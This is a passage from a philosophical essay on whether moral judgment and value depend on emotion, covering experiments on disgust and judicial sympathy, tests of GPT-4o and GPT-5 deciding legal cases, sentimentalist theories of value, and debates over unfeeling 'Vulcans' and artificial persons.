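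Koenigs and colleagues called the patients' answers "utilitarian" because they match what utilitarianism recommends, which is to do whatever produces the most well-being. Whether brain damage improved these people's moral judgment depends on whether utilitarianism is right about smothering the baby, and an experiment can't determine that. Greene has argued that we should trust the alarm less because it responds to things like whether one pushes a man or drops him through a trapdoor. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the philosopher Selim Berker replies that this argument assumes pushing makes no moral difference, which is itself a moral judgment. People who accept that judgment can reach Greene's conclusion without a brain scan, which wouldn't persuade anyone who rejects it. I think Berker is right.

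The patients' answers may also match the theory for unrelated reasons. In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) found that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. Someone can say yes because he cares a great deal about the people in hiding, or because killing a baby doesn't horrify him much, and a yes-or-no question can't separate the two. Another study of ventromedial patients is easier to assess. Young and colleagues (2010) found that the patients judged failed attempts to harm someone, including attempted murder, to be more permissible than other people did, which few moral theories would count as an improvement.

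### Disgust in the laboratory

Researchers can also induce an emotion unrelated to the case. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read a particular ordinary word. The participants then judged wrongdoing more harshly when its description contained the word, and some condemned a student who had only chosen topics for a discussion. Other experimenters induced disgust with a foul smell, a dirty desk or a bitter drink. These studies seemed to show that a passing emotion could change a moral verdict.

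*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies of that question. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. If one disgusted and one undisgusted participant were picked at random, the disgusted one would be harsher about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Even that figure may be too high, because studies that find nothing often go unpublished. The results of small studies vary a lot by chance, so some should show large effects and others no effect or the opposite one. If the latter are missing, the average is too high, and a statistical correction can estimate by how much. Landy and Goodwin's corrected estimate was −0.01, practically zero. They added that flaws common in the experiments made even the uncorrected figure an upper limit.

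This result helps May's rationalism because it weakens one of the main pieces of evidence that emotion drives moral judgment, the apparent effect of stray disgust. Prinz's view is less affected, since it doesn't require people to confuse disgust at a smell with disgust at an act. The experiments also leave open whether horror at a murder contributes to the judgment that murder is wrong, because it is hard to remove the horror without changing the murder. The result also weakens the argument that emotion should be kept out of moral decisions because it contaminates them, at least for disgust.

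### A war crimes appeal

Participants in these studies knew that nothing depended on their answers. Judges decide real cases and are trained to ignore some of what they feel. Their oaths also require them to put aside their feelings towards the people in front of them (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015, *Heart Versus Head*).

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested whether judges set sympathy aside when they apply the law. They gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was a general who had supplied an allied army that he knew was committing war crimes. The one legal question was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes or whether any substantial contribution is enough.

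*Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that randomly varied the defendant and the precedent, meaning the earlier decision that judges could consult. Some judges read about a Serb nationalist who had mocked the tribunal and shown no regret. Others read about a Croat who had contacts with NATO during the war and had since helped to lead a reconciliation commission. He deeply regretted the bloodshed but denied responsibility for the crimes. The two men had otherwise acted the same way during the war, and none of the differences between them had any legal bearing on guilt. One precedent rejected the "specifically directed" requirement at length, which favoured upholding the conviction. The other included the requirement in a brief definition, which favoured the defendant.

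The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 per cent, with the Croat's upheld less often. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2023) compared the judges with 91 students from elite law schools and found that the students, unlike the judges, followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

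The experiment recorded the judges' decisions, not their feelings, so it does not show that they sympathised with the Croat. The two defendants differed in nationality, politics and wartime contacts as well as in remorse, so some judges may have been reacting to the Serb's nationalism rather than the Croat's remorse. Because there was no neutral defendant for comparison, the results would look the same if the judges had felt nothing for the Croat and disliked the Serb. Ignoring the precedent was also not necessarily a legal mistake, since neither earlier decision was strictly binding on these facts.

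The effect was much smaller when Spamann and colleagues ran the experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, including the American ones. The judges upheld 81 per cent of the convictions overall, and the gap between the two defendants was nine percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about six times in a hundred. If the gap among the American judges was 45 points, a rough calculation puts the gap among the other judges at only about five. Precedent also had little effect outside the United States. Some judges there received a disguised version of the tribunal's actual decision in the same case, which had overturned the conviction, and they upheld the conviction only six points less often than judges whose precedent supported it.

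Earlier experiments had also found that sympathy for a party influences judges, though most of these experiments used short summaries and did not ask for written reasons. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, a review by Holste and Spamann (2023), describes the measured effect of the law itself as "puzzlingly weak". The American result is striking but comes from a small sample. It makes it likely that a defendant's character can sway judges on a question where it should not count, but it gives a poor estimate of how much.

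### The same cases, decided by AI models

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Its decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant was, so it resembled the students rather than the judges. Posner and Saran call this formalism, which means following the legal rules and disregarding other considerations.

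According to a summary of *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) then tried to make the model decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary, which another AI model drafted and the two researchers lightly edited, concludes that formalism is embedded in the model's architecture, but the experiment can't support that conclusion. The failure of a few prompts shows that the tendency was hard to change in one model, not what caused it.

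Training is a more likely explanation. In a 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that AI models learn the "official story" of law, meaning the reasons judges publish. The judges in the experiment left the defendant's character out of their reasons even though it seems to have influenced them. A model trained on millions of pages of such reasons would learn to leave it out too. If so, GPT-4o's formalism copies how judges write, and is weak evidence of how a lack of feeling affects judgment. Developers could presumably train an equally unfeeling system on judges' decisions rather than their reasons, and it might learn to favour remorseful Croat defendants. Emotional wording can also shift some AI models' moral ratings, as a later section describes.

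Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law should apply to a car accident involving more than one state. The answer could determine whether damages were capped. The researchers varied where the case was heard, the states where the accident happened and the parties lived, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so in about half of the cases.

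Sympathy had little to do with this result, so it is weak evidence for deciding without feeling. Which state's law governs a car accident is a technical question that leaves less room for sympathy than a war criminal's remorse does. The experimenters looked for an effect of sympathy and found no evidence of one, so the judges' mistakes must have come mostly from other causes. Some were plain errors of fact or law, according to the University of Chicago Law School report. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann also noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Those judges may have misread the law, or they may have thought that any injured person ought to be paid in full. In the second case, they would have departed from the rules for the sake of fairness, with no detectable influence from sympathy for the individual.

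### Bias or insight

The columnist Jason Willick, whom Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote, wrote that the war crimes result shows either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom. On the first reading, the law had already determined what counted towards guilt, and a man's regret ten years later cannot change whether he aided a massacre. The judges let that regret influence them but gave other reasons for their decisions, so the losing side had no chance to object. On this reading, a system that ignores the defendant's manner would treat him as the law requires.

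Posner and Saran prefer the other interpretation. They argue that a judge's ability to depart from a rule is a strength when following it would have bad results, and sympathy may help the judge notice when that is so. Legislators write rules in advance for typical cases, and a judge who is moved by the person in front of her may see sooner that a case is not typical. Their main evidence is that GPT-4o decided like the students. They say the model must therefore be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

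That inference is hasty. Experienced drivers are better than learners on the whole, but many check their mirrors less often. Judges could likewise be better than students at most judicial work but worse at disregarding a defendant's personality. Law schools grade students on applying precedents, so it isn't surprising that students apply them.

The war crimes appeal is also a poor example of sympathy revealing an injustice. The Serb and the Croat had given the same help, so if it was unjust to convict a general for help he had not aimed at the crimes, it was equally unjust for both. If sympathy had shown the judges that the rule was bad, they should have acquitted both men more often. Instead they treated the two differently, as bias would lead them to do. The Croat's remorse may have made punishment less appropriate for him, but courts can consider remorse at sentencing, and these judges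 had been asked about guilt.

*Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (2018), by the economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, tests the idea of judicial insight more directly by comparing juvenile court sentences in Louisiana with the results of the state university's football team. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after the team unexpectedly lost. Unexpected wins had no such effect. The extra time came from judges who had studied at that university, and fell mainly on Black defendants. A football result contains no information about a child's offence, so the extra time cannot reflect insight into the case.

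The study did not measure emotion either, but disappointment is the obvious explanation, given which judges were affected. An effect from a football match is compatible with the apparent lack of one from a foul smell. Landy and Goodwin examined mild disgust and judgments about how wrong something was, whereas a juvenile sentence involves wide discretion, and a judge who cares about the team may be upset for days. The pattern in court records could also have another cause, and evidence from one state should not carry too much weight.

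Even if the finding holds, it doesn't refute the claim that sympathy can reveal an injustice, because disappointment about football is not a response to the defendant. Someone could trust feelings about the case and distrust feelings brought in from outside, but the two are hard to tell apart. A judge who is harsher on Monday probably believes that the boy deserves it, and her written reasons will describe his offence, not the match. A court that relies on judges' feelings will get both kinds, and an appeal court reading the reasons could rarely separate them. Statistics over many cases can expose the football effect, but they can't show whether it affected a particular boy.

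Judges' experience therefore doesn't justify their departures from the rules. Some departures may be wise, but showing this requires examining what the judge noticed and whether it was a good reason to depart. That test works equally well when a machine proposes the departure.

### Does mercy need feeling?

The best argument for sympathy in court is that it encourages mercy. For example, a law might set a minimum of three years in prison for breaking into a pharmacy at night. A man might break in during a flood to get insulin for his daughter, leave money on the counter and report himself the next morning. Almost anyone would want him to receive less than three years, especially a judge who imagined what that night was like for him, but a system that applied the rule exactly would send him to prison for at least three.

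But feeling alone doesn't produce mercy, because the decider also needs discretion. A judge with no power to reduce the sentence would have to send him to prison too, however sorry she felt. In Norton and Rapoport's article, Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, says that if the law compels a bad result, she will "hold [her] nose and do it". She may add a footnote saying she dislikes the outcome, or urge the higher court to reconsider.

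Discretion without feeling might be enough. The legislature could add an exception for medical emergencies, and a machine could apply it. But no list of exceptions will be complete. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a general law will sometimes go wrong in a particular case, and that equity means correcting the law by deciding as the lawgiver would have if he had been there. The legislature could provide for such cases too, with a clause allowing a lower sentence whenever the usual one would be plainly unjust. It is still unclear whether a decider without feeling could tell when the clause applies.

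Sympathy helps people to do that because it makes them attend to details that an efficient reader would skip, such as the money on the counter. But people and machines can notice such details in other ways. S.M. could say which films most people would find frightening although they didn't frighten her, and GPT-4o picked out the facts that made the Croat sympathetic. It then set them aside because it was deciding guilt, and the law gave it no discretion to use them. A fairer test of whether a model can do what a merciful judge does would be to ask it to choose a sentence, with explicit permission to be lenient. Like Elliot and S.M., a person without the feeling might recognise a reason for leniency and still fail to act on it. A machine need not have this problem, since its designers can make it reduce the sentence whenever it finds such a reason. They would have to make a moral judgment about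 how much each reason should count, and their own sympathies may well have shaped that judgment.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether mercy requires feeling. Seneca, the Roman Stoic, advised the emperor Nero to be merciful but warned him against pity, which he considered a weakness, a response to a person's misery that disregards its cause. He thought a merciful ruler chooses a lighter punishment calmly. Martha Nussbaum, in *Equity and Mercy* (1993), connects mercy more closely with imagination. She thinks a good judge follows the offender's story as a reader follows a novel, imagining from the inside the difficulties that led to the crime. Jeffrie Murphy, writing with Jean Hampton in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), argues that if an offender deserves a lighter sentence, giving it is simply justice, and if he doesn't, a judge who gives it out of compassion neglects her duty to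 uphold the law.

The father in the pharmacy falls on the first side of Murphy's dilemma because he deserves leniency. A well-drafted rule or a capable machine could in principle grant it. Mercy beyond what someone deserves is more like a gift, and an automatic reduction in punishment is not a gift. If part of the value of such mercy lies in another person having considered the offender's life and cared what became of him, a system to which nothing matters could release him just as soon but couldn't provide that part.

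This gives some support to keeping a person in the decision, but it also has a drawback. People do not feel sympathy equally for everyone, and a judge may show mercy to an offender who reminds her of her own son but not to a stranger with the same record. Letting a person shorten the sentence that the rules prescribe, but never lengthen it, would limit the damage. A judge in a bad mood after a football match could then withhold mercy but could not add months. The stranger would still receive less mercy than the offender who reminds the judge of her son.

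Posner's own reason for keeping human judges is different. He said in his lecture that when a case is so close that it could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can ..." Flipping a coin takes no sympathy, so he wants the judge in such a case to be someone who can be questioned and blamed. A judge who felt no sympathy, like Kant's grieving philanthropist, could fill that role as well as a sympathetic one.

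## Whether value itself depends on emotion

Prison would be bad for the father who broke into the pharmacy, partly because of how he and his daughter would feel. That is true whether or not a judge needs sympathy to spare him. Some philosophers make the broader claim that all value depends on feeling. They say that if no creature had ever felt anything, nothing would have been good, bad or dangerous.

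An avalanche that hits a village is a disaster, but one that falls into a valley where nothing lives only moves snow and rock. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Smithies quotes in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, wrote that good and bad would have no place in a universe of stones, "for nothing matters to stones". Few people would disagree about stones, but there is dispute over what a universe would need for something in it to matter, and whether that has to include emotion.

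### From Hume to a formula

Hume looked for the wrongness of a murder and found only his own disapproval. He compared virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which many thinkers of his time located in the mind rather than in the object. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he wrote that taste works by "gilding or staining all natural objects" with colours borrowed from feeling. According to Kauppinen's *Sentimentalism* (2012), sentimentalists treat human reactions as the foundation of ethics. They see no need for a moral reality beyond the natural world or a moral law that binds every rational creature.

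If danger were simply whatever frightens people, nobody could be afraid of the wrong thing. But house spiders frighten many people and harm almost none, while carbon monoxide has no smell and may frighten nobody in the room where it is killing them. Modern sentimentalists therefore appeal to fitting reactions instead of actual ones:

*A thing is fearsome if and only if fear of it is fitting.*

The gas is fearsome under this formula even though nobody fears it, and the spider is not fearsome. The fear also has to be proportionate, so a wasp may merit some wariness but not terror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives similar formulas for other values. For example, someone is lovable if it is fitting to love them, whether or not anyone does.

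The moral version is that a person is blameworthy if and only if it is fitting to blame them, where blame involves an emotion such as resentment. Suppose a landlord disconnects a smoke alarm because the beeping annoys him, and a tenant dies in a fire. Resentment towards him is fitting, so he is blameworthy. He would still be blameworthy if nobody ever resented him, or if he were dying and confronting him would be cruel. If instead the alarm had failed because an electrician wired it wrongly, and the landlord could not have known, the tenant's family might still resent the landlord, but their resentment would not be fitting.

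In *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), one of the most developed modern versions of sentimentalism, D'Arms and Jacobson defend the formula only for what they call sentimental values, such as the funny, the shameful and the fearsome. They don't think moral wrongness can be explained as whatever merits guilt. In Greek myth, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can succeed at Troy. Even if this was what he morally ought to have done, they argue, guilt would fit, because he betrayed his child. Jonas Olson, who reviewed the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that the killing could be right overall but wrong in one respect, and that guilt could fit that respect. On his view, a sentimentalist account of morality is still possible.

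### Two gaps in the formula

An "if and only if" statement doesn't establish which side explains the other. A sentimentalist has to add that the bear is fearsome because fear of it is fitting. An opponent can accept the statement but say that fear is fitting because the bear is dangerous.

Someone who denies that value depends on emotion can still agree that people discover values through emotion. *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (2023) discusses Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed that human progress could justify executions. After watching one in Paris, he concluded that no theory of progress could. He already knew what a guillotine does, so he had not learned a new physical fact, and the paper suggests that an emotion changed his mind. But if Tolstoy's horror revealed that the execution was wrong, it was presumably wrong before he arrived, just as trees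 would still exist if everybody went blind.

Fear is a difficult case for sentimentalists because people can apparently define danger as a likelihood of harm, without mentioning fear. D'Arms and Jacobson deny that anyone can say when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without referring to the emotion, and Berker (2025) challenges them in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*. D'Arms and Jacobson seem right about amusement, since nobody has found a feature that all funny things share apart from being worth laughing at. Berker's challenge looks stronger for fear. But harm is also an evaluative idea, since losing a leg counts as a harm and a haircut usually doesn't. So danger may not depend on fear in particular, but it could still depend on feeling if nothing can harm a creature that feels nothing.

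The formula also doesn't require anyone to exist. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought the beautiful one was better. Someone who accepts the formula can agree, because the beautiful world would merit admiration even if nobody existed to admire it. A sentimentalist needs a different premise to conclude that nothing would be good without creatures that feel. The most plausible, which Smithies accepts, is that nothing can be good or bad *for* anyone in a world without consciousness, even a beautiful one.

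### The circle and the demon

The oldest objection to the formula is that it is circular. If fearing a bear means judging it to be fearsome, the formula becomes "a thing is fearsome if and only if it is fitting to judge it fearsome", which explains nothing. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the same problem for goodness, if desiring something involves thinking it good. According to *No good fit* (Bykvist 2009), philosophers have focused much less on identifying the right attitudes than on separating good reasons for them from bad ones.

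D'Arms and Jacobson answer the charge of circularity by describing emotions without using evaluative judgments. They identify fear by its goal, which is to avoid a threat, and by the urgent behaviour that serves this goal, such as fleeing, freezing or kicking and shouting. An animal with no concept of danger can behave this way. The answer works for fear if they can say what a threat is without relying on the concept of danger. But they concede that joy and sorrow have no obvious goal of this kind, and they leave love and hope off their provisional list of natural emotions. A sentimentalist would need those emotions to explain goodness, so the answer is least helpful for sentimentalism's most ambitious claim.

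John McDowell and David Wiggins accept the circle and say that neither the emotion nor the value comes first. Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, defends a version of this view. She argues that nobody can understand what "shameful" means without having taken on some of the values that give the word its point. She thinks D'Arms and Jacobson rely on such values themselves, for instance when they decide that anger is about offences rather than obstruction. If Yao is right, the circle is harmless, but emotion is no longer the foundation of value, because understanding the emotion already requires some grasp of the value. *The alchemists* (2025) raises a related doubt about whether D'Arms and Jacobson can ground values in human sentiments and also treat those values as fundamental.

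The other famous objection involves a demon who will hurt you unless you are afraid of an ordinary teacup. His threat gives you an excellent reason to fear the cup. If an emotion is fitting whenever there is enough reason to have it, the cup is fearsome, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons* traces the current form of the debate to a 2004 paper by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, *The Strike of the Demon*.

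Some philosophers reply that the demon gives you a reason to want to fear the cup, or to hire a hypnotist, but no reason to fear it. Thinking about his threat would indeed make most people afraid of him and not of the cup. Others say that a reason of the right kind must also be part of what the emotion is about. You fear a bear for its claws, but you wouldn't fear the cup for the demon's threat. This test fails if the demon demands that you admire him for his readiness to hurt anyone who doesn't. The threat is then both your reason for admiring him and what you would be admiring, even though he still isn't admirable.

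McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, think it is a mistake to define fittingness in terms of reasons. They treat fittingness as basic and explain reasons through it, so the demon can give you a reason to have a fear that doesn't fit. But this means they can't define fittingness in simpler terms. Olson similarly objects that *Rational Sentimentalism* leaves it unclear how anyone knows what is fitting. This matters less for fear than for shame, because people can often check whether something is dangerous but may disagree about what there is to check when deciding whether something is shameful.

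The moralistic fallacy is to treat an emotion as unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it. D'Arms and Jacobson give the example of Ben, who is ashamed that his parents were poor immigrants. Beth tells him he shouldn't be, because he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson say her reason has nothing to do with whether his shame is accurate. Yao replies that Beth may mean that shame fits only what a person is responsible for, in which case she is disputing its accuracy. Yao's reading is at least as natural as theirs. D'Arms and Jacobson are right to warn against the fallacy, but a moral objection to an emotion can also be an objection to how it represents the world.

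### If people had evolved differently

Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people had been raised under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If value depends on emotion, and emotion depends on evolution, then killing brothers would apparently have been good under those conditions.

Some dependence on evolution is harmless. An ant can fall from a roof unharmed, so the edge of the roof is dangerous to a person but not to an ant. Nobody concludes from this that the danger to the person is unreal. The case of the bees is more worrying because being killed is presumably as bad for their brothers as for anyone else's.

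A sentimentalist can answer that we should judge the bees by the emotions humans actually have. The killings would then be horrible however the killers felt, just as grass would still be green if everyone became colour-blind. But the bees could judge us by their emotions in the same way, and this answer gives no reason to prefer our emotions to theirs.

D'Arms and Jacobson accept that sentimental values provide reasons only for human beings. They decide which human concerns provide reasons by asking whether a concern is deep, meaning that people could not get rid of it or could do so only with great sacrifice, and wide, meaning that it is tied to many of their other commitments. Olson objects that fear of strangers may pass this test. D'Arms and Jacobson can reply that critical reflection undermines some universal tendencies, but Olson asks why it couldn't then undermine anger too. Yao makes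 the more basic objection that D'Arms and Jacobson infer what people have reason to care about from what people naturally care about. This objection is serious because a concern can be mistaken even if it is very hard to give up.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution is a bigger problem for realists, who believe that some things are valuable independently of everyone's evaluative attitudes. Natural selection has greatly influenced those attitudes. For example, parents who cared about their children left more descendants than parents who didn't. Street asks realists whether this influence had any connection with the independent truth about value.

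If natural selection shaped people's values with no connection to what is valuable independently of them, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for those values to be right. Street compares forming values this way to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there was a connection, realists have to say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect real values. A simpler explanation is that selection favoured caring about children because it led people to feed them, which it would have done whether or not children had any independent value.

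David Enoch, a realist, replies that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people towards attitudes that helped them survive, so it also pushed them towards attitudes that are partly correct, even though it was not responding to value. Street thinks this assumes what is in question, because Enoch relies on an evaluative belief that evolution would have given him whether or not it was true. Realists answer that people can't test all their evaluative beliefs at once without relying on any of them, just as they can't check their eyesight without looking at something. This seems a fair defence against total doubt. But biologists can explain how accurate eyesight helped animals avoid predators without first assuming that eyesight is accurate, and realists have no comparable explanation for evaluative beliefs.

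Street is a constructivist. She thinks that what is valuable for someone is whatever follows from that person's own evaluative attitudes, together with the non-evaluative facts. On this view, there is no coincidence to explain. She accepts the consequence that a perfectly consistent tyrant who valued torture above everything else would have reason to torture. The evaluative attitudes in her theory include desires and considered judgments as well as emotions, so her argument supports the claim that value depends on valuing. Emotion would be essential only if nobody could value anything without it.

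### Reasons that do not depend on emotion

Derek Parfit denied that value depends on emotion. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He understands what agony is like and knows he will hate it when it comes. Parfit thought the man had a strong reason to choose the ache, whatever he now felt or wanted. Street's view seems to imply that he might not.

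Realists disagree about what such reasons are. In *Replies to My Critics*, Jurjako agrees with one critic that Enoch may regard them as "metaphysically robust" features of reality, while Parfit accepted irreducible truths about reasons but not a strong claim about what exists. On both views, fear would not create the reason to avoid agony, though it might help someone notice the reason or act on it.

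Parfit's example gives only limited support to the idea that value could exist without feeling. The man's reason to avoid agony on Tuesday depends on how Tuesday will feel, though it doesn't depend on how he feels about it in advance. Parfit can say that the truth about agony would still hold in a universe where nothing could suffer, but it would give nobody a reason to do anything, because there would be no agony to avoid.

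The Kantian alternative gives rational agency the central role. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard starts from people's ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. They then need a reason, which they find in some conception of themselves, perhaps as a parent or a doctor. But they need such conceptions only because they have to act for reasons. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values anything must also value this rational nature in themselves and in everyone else who has it. If the argument works, Street's consistent tyrant is mistaken. Street replies that very little follows from being an agent as such, and that a person's particular values must come from somewhere else.

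Korsgaard doesn't mention fear or pleasure in her argument. But Kant seems to have doubted that purely rational beings would care about anything. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers cites a lecture in which Kant says that without pleasure and displeasure, rational beings would perceive objects "without being moved by them". Korsgaard also gives feeling a larger role in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), where an animal's good depends on its ability to experience its own condition as welcome or unwelcome. To test whether rational agency is enough, philosophers need an example of a rational agent that feels nothing.

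### The philosophical Vulcan

Chalmers describes a "philosophical Vulcan", an agent that consciously sees, thinks and acts but has no pleasure, pain or emotion. The name comes from *Star Trek*, whose Vulcans are less extreme because they have emotions and learn to control them. No known human is a philosophical Vulcan. Even Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, has plenty of positive experiences.

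Chalmers thinks you may not kill a Vulcan, who has no feelings, to save yourself an hour's drive, and should not kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. In his view, killing a Vulcan is roughly as bad as killing a human. For people who don't share this intuition, he offers the case of humans whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see how removing the last trace of feeling could make them worthless. If they matter much less, then actual people with a narrow emotional range also matter less, which Chalmers calls monstrous.

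The argument is less decisive than it looks. A small difference can be important if it determines whether a creature has a point of view from which things go well or badly. Someone who believes this can hold that all creatures with such a point of view matter equally, however strong or weak their feelings are. But they would have to explain why faint pleasure creates that point of view and a lifelong commitment to science does not.

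Smithies thinks people find Vulcans valuable partly because they fail to imagine them properly. An injured motorcyclist who can't feel his body may still be pleased to have survived, so a Vulcan must lack more than bodily sensations. It must also feel no satisfaction when it proves a theorem and no disappointment when the proof fails. Smithies distinguishes having moral status, which means mattering for one's own sake, from being morally significant in some other way. Destroying a rainforest to shorten a commute would be monstrous, even though the rainforest has no welfare. Chalmers answers that killing a Vulcan would be about as bad even if its death affected nobody else.

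Smithies describes the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor and has conscious perceptions and simple thoughts. It can think "That is red", but it is indifferent to red things and to whether it goes on existing. Smithies argues that bringing red objects closer wouldn't benefit the Blob and that destroying it wouldn't harm it. He appeals to Railton's principle that a person's good must be something the person could find at least somewhat attractive.

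Unlike the Blob, a Vulcan scientist has a goal. Smithies replies that a goal without feeling is only a disposition to act. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees, with no interest in music or news and no pleasure in doing it. Quinn thought this urge gives the man no reason to turn on radios. On Smithies's theory, really wanting something involves a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought of having it, so a Vulcan wants nothing. Chalmers points out that the scientist, unlike the man with the radios, believes its goal is important. He also cites neuroscientific evidence that separate brain systems produce wanting and liking, and that either can occur without the other.

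Luke Roelofs takes a position between them. He holds that a creature has moral status if it has conscious states that can rationally motivate it to act. He leaves open whether these must include pleasure or displeasure, so Vulcans might qualify if their conscious judgments can motivate them in the right way. Chalmers prefers this to requiring feeling, but worries that it would exclude a being that only thought, say about mathematics, and had no motives. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) suggests another compromise, on which nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad in itself, but its lack of feeling may be bad for it compared with the life it could have. In that case, we would have strong moral reasons to give it feelings if we could.

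Roelofs's position seems the most defensible. Smithies is persuasive about the Blob, which has no concerns that anyone could respect. But his argument about the scientist depends on his theory of desire, and people often pursue something because they think it important, without looking forward to any pleasure. Even if Smithies is right, his theory requires only some capacity for pleasure or displeasure. A creature that enjoyed music and never felt fear would meet that requirement, as Jo Cameron does, so his theory doesn't make fear essential to value.

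### Persons who feel nothing

Vulcans are conscious, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI system with no experience of any kind could in principle be a person. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted people as free and equal citizens because they have two "moral powers". The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which involves understanding fair terms of cooperation and being moved to act on them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience.

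Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think liberals shouldn't add sentience as a further requirement for personhood. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite deep disagreements about religion and philosophy, so he avoided controversial claims about the mind or soul. A rule that only sentient beings can be persons would make political equality depend on one of those claims. They add that human dignity comes from abilities such as moral reasoning, not from "the qualities we share with shrimp".

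They do not believe that current AI systems have the two powers, or that future systems will develop them unless designers deliberately build them in. A person would also need lasting commitments, so a model that runs for a few minutes would probably not qualify. If designers did build a system that qualified, liberals could change Rawls's conception to exclude it, abandon that conception, give the system the same rights as humans, or accept it as a person while reconsidering what different kinds of persons owe each other. They tentatively favour the last option, partly because artificial persons might differ from humans in what they need to continue existing. One of the two authors had earlier defended abandoning the conception.

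The disagreement about Vulcans also affects Rawls's first power, which includes an effective desire to act justly, because Smithies would deny that an unfeeling system can desire anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can reply that, for political purposes, the system only needs to reliably understand fair terms and act on them because they are fair. That might justify giving it a vote or holding it to a contract. It is less clear what we would owe it if breaking the contract could not be bad for it. Their argument is therefore stronger as an account of political standing than as evidence that value can exist without feeling.

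Mogensen suggests in *Desire fulfilment and consciousness* that an individual could have emotions without consciousness, and that there are good grounds for giving such an individual moral standing. If so, emotions might matter for the role they play in a creature's life, whether or not the creature feels them.

### Who has to feel

Suppose that Smithies is right and nothing can be good or bad for a creature that feels nothing. If efficient machines that feel nothing replaced every creature that feels, nobody would be left to benefit from their efficiency. So some creatures must feel if anyone is to benefit, but it doesn't follow that the decision-maker must be one of them. A toothache is bad because the patient feels it, and the dentist has a reason to treat it without feeling one. The collapse of a burning staircase would be terrible for the firefighters and the child whether a person or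 a machine had given the order.

An unfeeling system may have no reasons for what it does, but it can still serve people's reasons, as a smoke alarm does. A better objection to relying on such a system comes from Yao's claim that nobody can fully understand an evaluative concept from outside the practices that give it meaning. If she is right, the system might sort familiar cases correctly and then misjudge a new kind of loss or humiliation. But this is a doubt about the system's competence, which its record on new cases could help to settle. A realist who thinks value does not depend on emotion could have the same doubt.

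The dependence would still restrict how people use such a system. Its designers would have to learn what counts as a loss from creatures to whom losses matter, since studying fires alone would not be enough. They would also have to correct the system if it began to pursue something that none of those creatures had reason to care about.

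## Whether a life is better with fear in it

Even if things matter only to creatures that feel, those creatures might live better without fear. Most people think of fear much as they think of pain, as unpleasant but worth having because it keeps them from harm. Someone who could get the same protection in another way would lose nothing by giving up fear, unless fear is also valuable for its own sake.

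Fear might also be an inseparable part of something else that has final value. A father whose daughter is missing is afraid because he loves her, and it is hard to imagine removing the fear without changing the love. Most philosophical defences of fear are of this kind.

### The Stoic case for removing it

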